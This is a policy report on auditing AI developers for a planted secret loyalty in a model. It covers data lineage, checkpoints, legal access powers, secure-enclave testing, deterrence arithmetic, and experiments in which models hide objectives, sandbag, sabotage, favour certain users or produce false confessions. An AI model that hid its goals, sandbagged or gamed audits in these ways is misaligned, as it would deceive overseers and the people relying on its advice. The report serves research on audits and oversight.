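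A dishonest company could show the auditor a clean model and serve customers a different one. The auditor therefore needs the weights of every model in use, including versions made for particular customers, and should regularly compare a digital fingerprint of the inspected weights with one from the weights in service. Banerjee and Aarne suggest building that check into the hardware, which would make the result harder to fake. Customer-specific versions must be included because, if only a government's version favours one supplier, an audit of the public product will miss it.

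The excuse that a model picked up its preference by accident from internet text is much weaker if earlier checkpoints show that the preference was absent after pretraining and appeared during post-training. Checkpoints can also reduce the number of training examples the auditor has to read. Suppose the fictional developer saved one after every tenth of post-training, and the favouritism first appears between two consecutive checkpoints. The auditor can start with the 100,000 examples used between them instead of all 1,000,000, which would take six evaluators about three and a half weeks to read instead of about 35. This works only if the auditor can already get the model to show its favouritism. If the 250 suspect examples are spread throughout the run, the saving may disappear.

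Post-training data and lineage are probably the most important items on the list, because they can reveal an order hidden inside legitimate work. Reading the examples may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI filter failed to remove harmful data even though it had been told what to look for.

Lineage gives the auditor evidence even when no example looks bad. 250 harmless-looking examples deserve attention if they entered the dataset through one person's account after the usual review had closed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every change to the data and which model produced each AI-written example. For data from outside suppliers, they suggest recording everyone who handled it. An insider could falsify these records too, though cryptographic commitments might reduce that risk.

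Auditors would need the training code and logs as well as the data, because a company could hand over all its data and still lie about how it used them. In reinforcement learning, for example, an auditor who saw only the data could miss a biased scoring rule in the code. Logs show which data went into each run. If they account for less computing power than the company used, the company may not have disclosed every run. Ideally the auditor would repeat the training and compare the results, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that training doesn't come out exactly the same each time. A mismatch would therefore not prove that the company lied.

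Permission records show who could change the data, who approved the release and who granted exceptions to the rules. This makes it harder for a guilty executive to blame a junior engineer for what an auditor finds. But the auditor can't assume that the controls worked as intended. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that their current defences are not enough to stop sophisticated insiders.

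The records should cover AI agents as well as people, since an executive could give the order to an agent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments start with three areas, one of which is the security controls and permissions for a developer's internal agents.

Executives' messages can disprove the claim that subordinates acted on their own. At Level 3, auditors get the internal messages that relate to safety and security, but an executive is unlikely to describe a secret order in those terms. Auditors would do better to start with all messages between the leadership and the people who handled the suspect data, from the weeks before the data appeared. This search would cover more subjects but fewer people. Finding nothing would not clear anyone, because an executive could have given the order aloud.

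The auditor should choose interviewees from a complete staff list that includes contractors and former employees, so that the company can't hand-pick them. There is a little evidence that some insiders want outside scrutiny. Brundage told The Decoder that AVERI's donors included employees of leading AI companies, whom he described as "people who know where the bodies are buried". But donating to an institute is much less risky than giving evidence against an employer.

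**Computers the company does not control.** Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deep access without leaking the weights. Auditors can run experiments through an interface that stops them from copying the weights, develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. These arrangements protect the weights much better than they protect the audit, because the company could still falsify results, or watch the tests and retrain the model to pass them.

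The decisive tests should run on machines that the company cannot watch or alter. If the auditor uses AI agents to read the evidence, those agents should run on another developer's model. Sending the weights to an outside facility would give thieves another place to steal them from, so the best compromise may be a locked room inside the company's data centre, with machines that only the auditor can operate.

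## The case for access compelled by law

A guilty chief executive can refuse, delay or narrow a voluntary audit without breaking any law. Some campaigners and legislators conclude that auditors can get adequate access to such a company only if the law compels it.

In CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, says government should lead because developers "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". Fathom, a policy nonprofit, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the public relies almost entirely on what developers "choose to tell us". It wants the government to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026)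 that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

A legal requirement to grant access also makes refusing itself a violation, so the authorities can act on a refusal without first proving that the model is loyal to anyone.

Developers have accepted part of this argument. OpenAI backed compulsory IVO assessments in September, though not the whole federal bill that contains them. But the bill would let each developer choose its own IVO.

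### What the laws allow

The European Union can already examine the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model.

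Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the result, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The X Radio reports that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

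The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a third party annually to check that they follow their own published safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period would also have to retain an IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

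Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. The information the probe can obtain depends on which powers the FTC uses. The strongest is the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony.

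| Law or inquiry | Who may demand access | To what | Can they compel staff to answer? | Who selects the auditor | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documentation, other information needed to check compliance, and the model, including source code | No | The Commission, which may appoint independent experts | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
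| Illinois SB 315 | The company's auditor | Reasonably necessary materials, unredacted | Apparently not | The company | Up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company's auditor or IVO | Records, systems, staff and other information reasonably necessary for the work | No, though the company must make staff available | The company, which must use a licensed IVO if it is in the largest class | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
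| FTC inquiry | FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | Yes | The FTC's own staff investigate | A court order to comply, then punishment for defying the court |

California has done less than the publicity suggested. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same day. CIO Dive describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 as a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An analysis for the California State Assembly defined an IVO as an auditor that a state agency had designated for its expertise. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said California was leading because Washington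 was "unable or unwilling" to.

But neither law appears to require a developer to admit an auditor. Participation was voluntary in an earlier version of SB 813, according to notes by the reading group AI Among Humans. If it still is, the company selects the auditor, decides what to show and faces no penalty for refusing. The fictional chief executive could ignore both laws. The laws would be more useful if another law required an audit, because the state would already have a list of vetted auditors.

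### Would these powers reach the fictional developer?

American safety laws are poorly suited to a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A model that steers government contracts to one supplier would probably meet none of these conditions.

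The bill also treats unauthorised modification of the weights as a critical safety incident, but the chief executive would say he had authorised it. An Illinois Senate amendment was narrower, counting such a modification only if it led to death or injury.

These definitions matter because the auditor can demand only what is reasonably necessary for the audit. The company's lawyers could argue that 1,000,000 post-training examples have nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. The auditor would have a better claim to the permission logs, because a developer's framework must cover how it protects the weights from unauthorised modification. A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office specify how much access developers must give, which would give the lawyers fewer grounds to object.

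In Illinois, and in the federal bill's yearly audits, the auditor checks the company against its own framework, which the suspect helps to write. A guilty chief executive can make sure that the framework doesn't cover orders from the top. The federal bill would limit this somewhat, because regulators would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The European Commission has a better claim to the training data. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers risks to public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. A model that slants its advice to ministers would fit that description. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they selected it. The Commission can also request further information, and it could probably use that power to get the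 training examples themselves and the logs of who changed them.

The FTC would need grounds to suspect deception, which shouldn't be hard to find if the company had marketed the model as impartial. It could then demand the data, the logs and the executives' messages.

Only the FTC could make the five engineers answer. It can serve a demand on an individual and question her under oath, although she could refuse to incriminate herself. It could use the permission logs to decide which of the 200 to question first. An IVO would have to rely on the company to make its staff available, and the bill's access clause would not stop a company lawyer from sitting in on the interviews. The FRONTIER Act also lacks a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, which Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026),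 had.

The chief executive would hear about most of these inquiries early. The Commission addresses its requests to the company and has to state their purpose. An IVO would ask the company for records, then send each report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the chief executive would read the evidence against him as soon as the government did.

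The bill does leave two routes that are less likely to alert the company. An IVO could refer a violation, such as a refusal to hand over records, to the Attorney General, and the bill does not require it to tell the company first. Members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially, so one of the five engineers might do so if the loyalty counted as an incident. The FTC can also start an investigation quietly, for instance by talking to former employees. But one of its officials confirmed the current probe to Reuters on 30 September, so a guilty executive has already had plenty of warning.

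Fines might not deter the chief executive either. Suppose the fictional developer has revenue of $20 billion a year. The Illinois maximum for a single violation would be $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. Under the federal bill, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or 1.8%, and the European maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. Because the company would pay these fines, the chief executive might well prefer any of them to discovery. He has more to fear from the obstruction statute that Congress passed after Enron, which makes destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

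### Objections to compulsion

Laws that compel access can be delayed. Illinois legislators postponed the start of their law from 2027 to 2028. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a November hearing but called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The two sponsors have since diverged. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this targeted. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of changes that would preserve state laws offering more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*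 (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Even after the bill passed, the government would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. Companies might also sue. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said in March that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

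Supporters can reply that the Commission and the FTC already have their powers, and that a late law would still cover later models. But a guilty executive could delete evidence in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would make companies keep audit reports and supporting materials for five years, which wouldn't protect training data that no auditor has yet requested. A separate duty to preserve training data and logs would be a cheap improvement.

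The right to inspect post-training data is of little use to people who don't know what to look for, and expertise is scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told CNBC that the evaluation field was "not robust enough right now". The usual reply is that a legal requirement would bring in customers and money. Some money has already come. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The FRONTIER Act would also let IVOs subcontract specialised work. But training investigators takes longer than raising money, and an IVO would compete with the developers for the same people.

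Compulsory audits could lead to leaks because they would give more outsiders access to trade secrets and possibly to the weights. The bill would let companies restrict the yearly auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on the premises. An IVO would face only restrictions "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Material that reached the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

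These precautions are sensible, but a ban on copying also helps a guilty company. An auditor who cannot take away a copy of the data, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, cannot show later that the company changed it.

Officials could use an inspection to punish a company they dislike. Congressional committees can also compel records and testimony, and Democrats won control of both chambers in November. When somebody suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey joked about having to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, Lau and colleagues report. The FTC took a side in the dispute over state AI laws in July, when it sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No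 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

An official could also protect a friend by declining to investigate. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license auditors, and the department's independence is already in dispute. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's legal team contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

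The bill guards against an administration friendly to the developer mainly by involving the states. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the IVO's reports and could sue the developer themselves. But if the federal Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect the chief executive could therefore delay the state's case by filing its own suit and pursuing it slowly.

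## The case that deep access costs too much or proves too little

Negotiated access, compulsory inspections and audits built to withstand lies all expose a developer's weights, data and staff to outsiders. Some sceptics think this is dangerous, because each extra person with access increases the risk that the weights or trade secrets will leak. Others would accept that risk for a conclusive audit, but doubt that any audit can rule out wrongdoing by leaders determined to hide it.

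### More people near the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets, for almost nothing, a model that was very expensive to train. Evaluators may also need a version without safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, acknowledge that developers have good reason to restrict such versions, which could do more harm if misused.

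*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists ways an external evaluation could go wrong. A careless evaluator might expose login details, a disgruntled contractor might leak what they have seen, or a foreign intelligence service might break into the evaluator's systems to steal model weights or manipulate the results.

Attackers have already targeted an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents, both of which it called near-misses. In March somebody stole a key to publicly available models from a server set up by a METR researcher, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, systematically probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive material from AI companies' models, though it believes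 the attackers never found the flaw that would have let them read it.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because an evaluator can simply remember them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival might pay well for a single training technique. Developers' fear of such leaks is plausible, especially since, according to Reuters, they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

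Secrecy also reduces what the public gets in return for the risk. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he thought publishing the causes of the speedup would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster.

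However, the risk from giving evaluators access should be compared with the risk a developer already runs. The fictional developer gives 200 engineers access to post-training, and six evaluators would increase that number by 3%. If the evaluators worked on the same premises under the same controls, they would probably add little to the risk of theft. Sending the weights to a second organisation would add much more, because it would have its own servers and could make its own mistakes.

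### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. The auditor may need the weights and the training data. The developer wants to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits, but the easiest way to check is to watch the tests, which the auditor wants to keep secret.

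Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test and made the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. It could write that software because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

One solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts whatever it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that uses one:

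1. Either side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check this against the software they agreed to trust.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the test questions and the code that analyses the answers. Either can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
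4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model. AVERI tested it with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test. This was a big advance on the 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute, which used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

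The trial fell short of the full procedure in ways that matter when the developer is a suspect. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to the agreed list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could cheat an enclave's users only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. But in this trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. If Google's leaders had been the suspects, AVERI would have relied on their company to vouch for the enclave. An auditor should insist on another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

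Frontier models also need many linked machines, whereas the trial used a single Nvidia processor. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep a developer's data private in remote evaluations, but they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They judged homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, far from ready for modern language models. According to Trask and colleagues, computing power is no longer the main obstacle to enclave tests, and legal agreements and code review take more effort.

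For an auditor investigating a secret loyalty, the main benefit is that the chief executive can't see the questions, and so can't train the model to answer them well. The auditor would still have to check that customers were using the same weights, and would need the training data to find out who put the loyalty there.

### Keeping secrets on the premises

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations because the weights and data can stay under the developer's control. Reuters reported that company devices had to stay in the building during OpenAI's summer pilot. That rule protects OpenAI well, but a guilty executive could use those devices to see what the auditor was looking for. A locked room with machines that only the auditor can operate is better. If the developer worries about what happens inside, a third party could keep a sealed log and open it only if there is evidence of a leak.

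Evaluators can also limit what each of their own staff knows. METR (2026) checks backgrounds and references, and has new staff practise deflecting awkward questions. It refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" and shows their output only to the researchers evaluating them. METR published these rules a month before the March theft. They did not prevent it, but limiting each person's access seems to have reduced the damage, because the researcher whose server the thief broke into had no access to sensitive material.

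OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods to keep knowledge from passing between developers. A cool-off period is usually a wait before someone takes a job that might conflict with their last one. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would be a modest restriction for individuals but a more serious one for whole organisations, because METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are few substitutes for METR.

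Confidentiality agreements need an exception for reporting wrongdoing. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties, but warn that legal safeguards should not weaken whistleblower protections. Without that exception, a chief executive who ordered wrongdoing could use a contract meant to protect training techniques to silence an evaluator who discovered the order.

### What a clean report is worth

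Even a secure audit may still prove too little. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag after Anthropic gave METR access. In his experience of auditing large systems, two auditors make real discoveries in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have METR there than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

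More auditors could review more material, but they might still fail to recognise a well-hidden loyalty. Detection rates for narrow loyalties have been low in experiments, and there is no general theoretical guarantee that an auditor can find every hidden behaviour in a model.

A clean report can do harm if readers think it covers more than it does. A ministry that reads "independently assessed" may stop checking for itself, even if the assessors never investigated whom the model favours. Mother Jones made a similar complaint about OpenAI's pilots, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine.

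The obvious remedy is for auditors to report what they did not examine. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Apollo's promise to include the questions it couldn't assess in each of its two reports. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce described its staff's working conditions when it announced its pilot. These disclosures should go near the top of a report, in words a minister's adviser would understand, such as "We did not test whether this model favours the company's leaders."

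Even a scrupulous auditor can list only the gaps she knows about. If the chief executive has hidden an entire dataset from the auditor, her list of what she couldn't examine won't include it.

### Deterrence needs less than proof

An audit that cannot prove a chief executive innocent may still discourage him from giving the order. Suppose the fictional developer expects an auditor to read a random 1% of its post-training data, or 10,000 examples. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person about two weeks. The sample would contain an average of 2.5 of the 250 suspect examples and would have a 92% chance of containing at least one.

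If the auditor recognised one suspect example in ten (an illustrative figure), her chance of catching at least one would be about 22%.

A clean report from such an audit is weak evidence of innocence. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of guilt should lower that only to about 8%, even if the auditor never raises false alarms. But a chief executive deciding whether to give the order would face more than a one in five chance of exposure. If he gave it for five models and the audits were independent, the chance of at least one catching him would be about 71%.

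Whether that would deter him depends on how much he could gain or lose. For a single audit, giving the order isn't worth the risk if 0.22 times his loss from exposure exceeds 0.78 times his gain from success, which means the loss must be more than about three and a half times the gain. He also needs accomplices, who may be easier to deter. An engineer who stands to gain a bonus and could lose her career has much less reason to take the risk than he does.

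The 22% may be too high, because the suspect examples could all look alike. If an auditor who misses one would miss them all, her chance of success falls to about 9%, and repeating the audit with the same methods adds little. The sample must also be unpredictable, because if the chief executive knows which examples the auditor will read, he can keep the suspect ones out. Secrecy about the tests therefore contributes to deterrence.

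Audits would not deter some people at all. A leader who expects the model to help him seize power may also expect to escape punishment. The fictional chief executive has already given his order, so a new audit regime would come too late to stop him from creating the loyalty, though it might lead him to remove it or refrain from using it.

Doubt about how much an audit can prove is therefore a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of innocence, but a much weaker reason to abandon audits, provided that wrongdoers would face serious consequences if exposed.

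### Buying from several developers

A customer who distrusts audits can instead use models from several developers and compare their answers. A government office choosing a supplier, for example, could ask three developers' models the same question. If one model kept recommending a particular company and the others did not, officials would have a reason to investigate, and they would not need access to the weights to notice the difference. The office would also be asking real questions in the setting where it uses the models. If questions from that office activated a model's hidden loyalty, staff would trigger it without having to guess the activation condition.

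Models that nobody has tampered with often disagree, though, so one odd recommendation would show very little. Officials would need many comparisons, and a model that slanted its advice only on rare, important decisions might not give them enough. Disagreement also wouldn't show which model had been tampered with or who had ordered it. The comparison could fail altogether if the developers had bought tainted data from the same supplier.

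Comparing models' actions is also much harder than comparing their advice. When a model works for hours as an agent, writing software or managing accounts, running two more models on the same job multiplies the cost, and their work may differ for innocent reasons. Officials could require human approval for important actions, but this would help little if the person approving them relied on that model's own description of what it had done.

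Diversification protects customers least from what happens inside the developer. The fictional company may use its own model to write its code, guard its systems and help train the next model, and buying from three suppliers would not give an outside customer any check on that work.

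## What auditors find with different access to the model and its data

How much an audit deters wrongdoing depends on how often auditors find it. Researchers measure this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking human or AI auditors to identify it. These tests leave out much of what a real investigation would have, such as staff interviews and executives' messages, and most use models far smaller than those leading developers sell. They are still the best evidence on how much more auditors find with access to the weights or training data than by only questioning the model.

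### Human auditors in blind tests

Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern in March 2025 with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the automatic scorer that rates a model's answers during training. Four teams with differing amounts of access investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of biases at 52 and notes that even tens of hours of work were not enough for every team. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that, in the same research, tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity could recover the aim, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

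Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The test also included no models without a problem, so no team could wrongly flag one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, set a harder task. They gave a team of three or four auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, or concealing how capable they were. The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading transcripts and inspecting internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

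White-box access gave the team mixed evidence. Its probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model, but they also wrongly flagged models that behaved oddly without sandbagging. Further training worked better, since a single demonstration of a correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, although it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty couldn't easily use this method, because she would have to know what the loyal behaviour was before she could demonstrate it.

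Taylor and colleagues describe their design as "representative of the case of a malicious developer seeking to fool evaluators". The poor result is therefore directly relevant to a company whose leaders are suspects, but one team and a handful of models are too few to establish a detection rate.

Auditors did much better when nobody had trained the models to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's own methods in which a person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two innocent ones. A chief executive who wanted a secret loyalty would presumably want the model to hide it, so the sandbagging result is probably the better guide.

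### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so researchers have built AI agents to do the investigating. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for examining the model's internals. It solved the Marks puzzle in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

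AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One of the behaviours is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It talks to the suspect model, may use one additional tool, and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. Every model has a hidden behaviour and a wrong guess is not penalised, so the success rates are higher than a real auditor should expect.

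With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which needed only black-box access, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings of text, and the investigator saw how the suspect model continued them. White-box tools never matched the best black-box ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the hardest group. One white-box tool, which adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions.

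This result is good evidence that access to the weights adds little for a weak automated investigator. It is much weaker evidence about what METR's researchers could do with the weights, and so about whether rigorous audits need white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often had good evidence and failed to use it. With one model, whose hidden habit was to cheat on impossible programming problems, a white-box tool showed internal activity connected with the format of programming contests. The investigator then asked generic questions about coding and puzzles, where a skilled person might have followed the clue.

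Another AuditBench model resembles the procurement model in that its favouritism depends on who is asking. It gives Anthropic employees nothing but praise for their work and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. The investigator had more success by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated staff of different companies. This gave the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could try the same on a government's version of the fictional developer's model, and see whether a particular office appeared repeatedly. This may not work, though, since a similar method that Lamerton and Roger tried on their loyal models found nothing until they told the auditor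 who the principal was.

Automated results also depend heavily on the auditor's setup. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a widely used tool in which one AI invents a scenario and talks to the suspect model while others score the conversation. The study measured how often models cheated on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor some real software to draw on lowered one average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records of the suspect model's earlier behaviour, with a description of the test they came from, raised another from 1.7 to 6.1, and the description alone produced most of that rise. The study found no consistent effect for the two other kinds of misconduct it examined.

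A developer that supplies the auditor's background material could alter the score without changing the model. When the company's leaders are suspects, the auditor should choose the material herself, decide how the test will be set up before seeing any results, and run exactly the same test on other companies' models.

### What the training data adds

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between kinds of access. The paper is about customers who misuse a developer's fine-tuning service, which lets them train a model further on their own data. An AI auditor had to tell eight harmful models from five innocent ones. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. They recorded how many audits of harmful models raised the alarm when false alarms were limited to 1% of audits of innocent models.

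| What the auditor could do | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| Read individual training examples | 23.1% |
| Both of these | 20.3% |
| Both, and run a test of harmful behaviour adapted to what the data suggested | 47.7% |
| All of these, and also get summaries of the whole dataset and run code | 56.2% |

Questioning alone was nearly useless because the auditor didn't know what to ask, but it could get ideas for questions from the training data. This result, from a test with no white-box access, is a strong argument for giving auditors the data. The exact figures are less reliable because each set of tools had only 100 audits of innocent models, so the 1% limit on false alarms depends on roughly one audit. One combination of tools that left out running code detected just 4.2% at that limit, but 59.5% when the researchers allowed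 5% false alarms.

What auditors find also depends on how much of the data they read. In one of the harmful datasets, only 1% of the examples were bad, and an auditor who looked at a few examples tended to miss them. Summaries of the whole dataset led to their discovery. The fictional developer's 250 suspect examples make up 0.025% of its post-training data, a share 40 times smaller.

Pooling audits also helped here. A senior AI auditor that reviewed ten separate audits before reaching a verdict detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same access. This supports Brundage's call for several audit teams, at least where each team forms its own view first.

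Harmful training data can look innocent, even to a careful reader who examines every example.

### Comparing checkpoints

An auditor who has an earlier checkpoint can ask what changed. Kocher and colleagues do this without looking inside the model. At each point in a piece of ordinary web text, a language model gives every word that could come next a score. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For a word *v* after a text *x*, the method calculates

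change in score = (score of *v* after training) − (score of *v* before training).

One method is to record which words' scores rose most at each point in a text, then count which of those words recur across thousands of points. A model fine-tuned on baking documents may give "cake" a higher score even in a text about something else. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases, without researchers having to guess the biases first.

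This could suit a cautious developer, because the auditor needs only the two models' scores, not the weights. At the fictional developer, she would look for the name of the chief executive or the favoured supplier. But ordinary post-training also teaches a model about its maker, so the chief executive's name could rise for innocent reasons. The signal at the fictional developer is also much fainter. In the main test of dilution, researchers mixed in up to twice as much unrelated text as relevant text, whereas the developer's ratio is about 4,000 to one.

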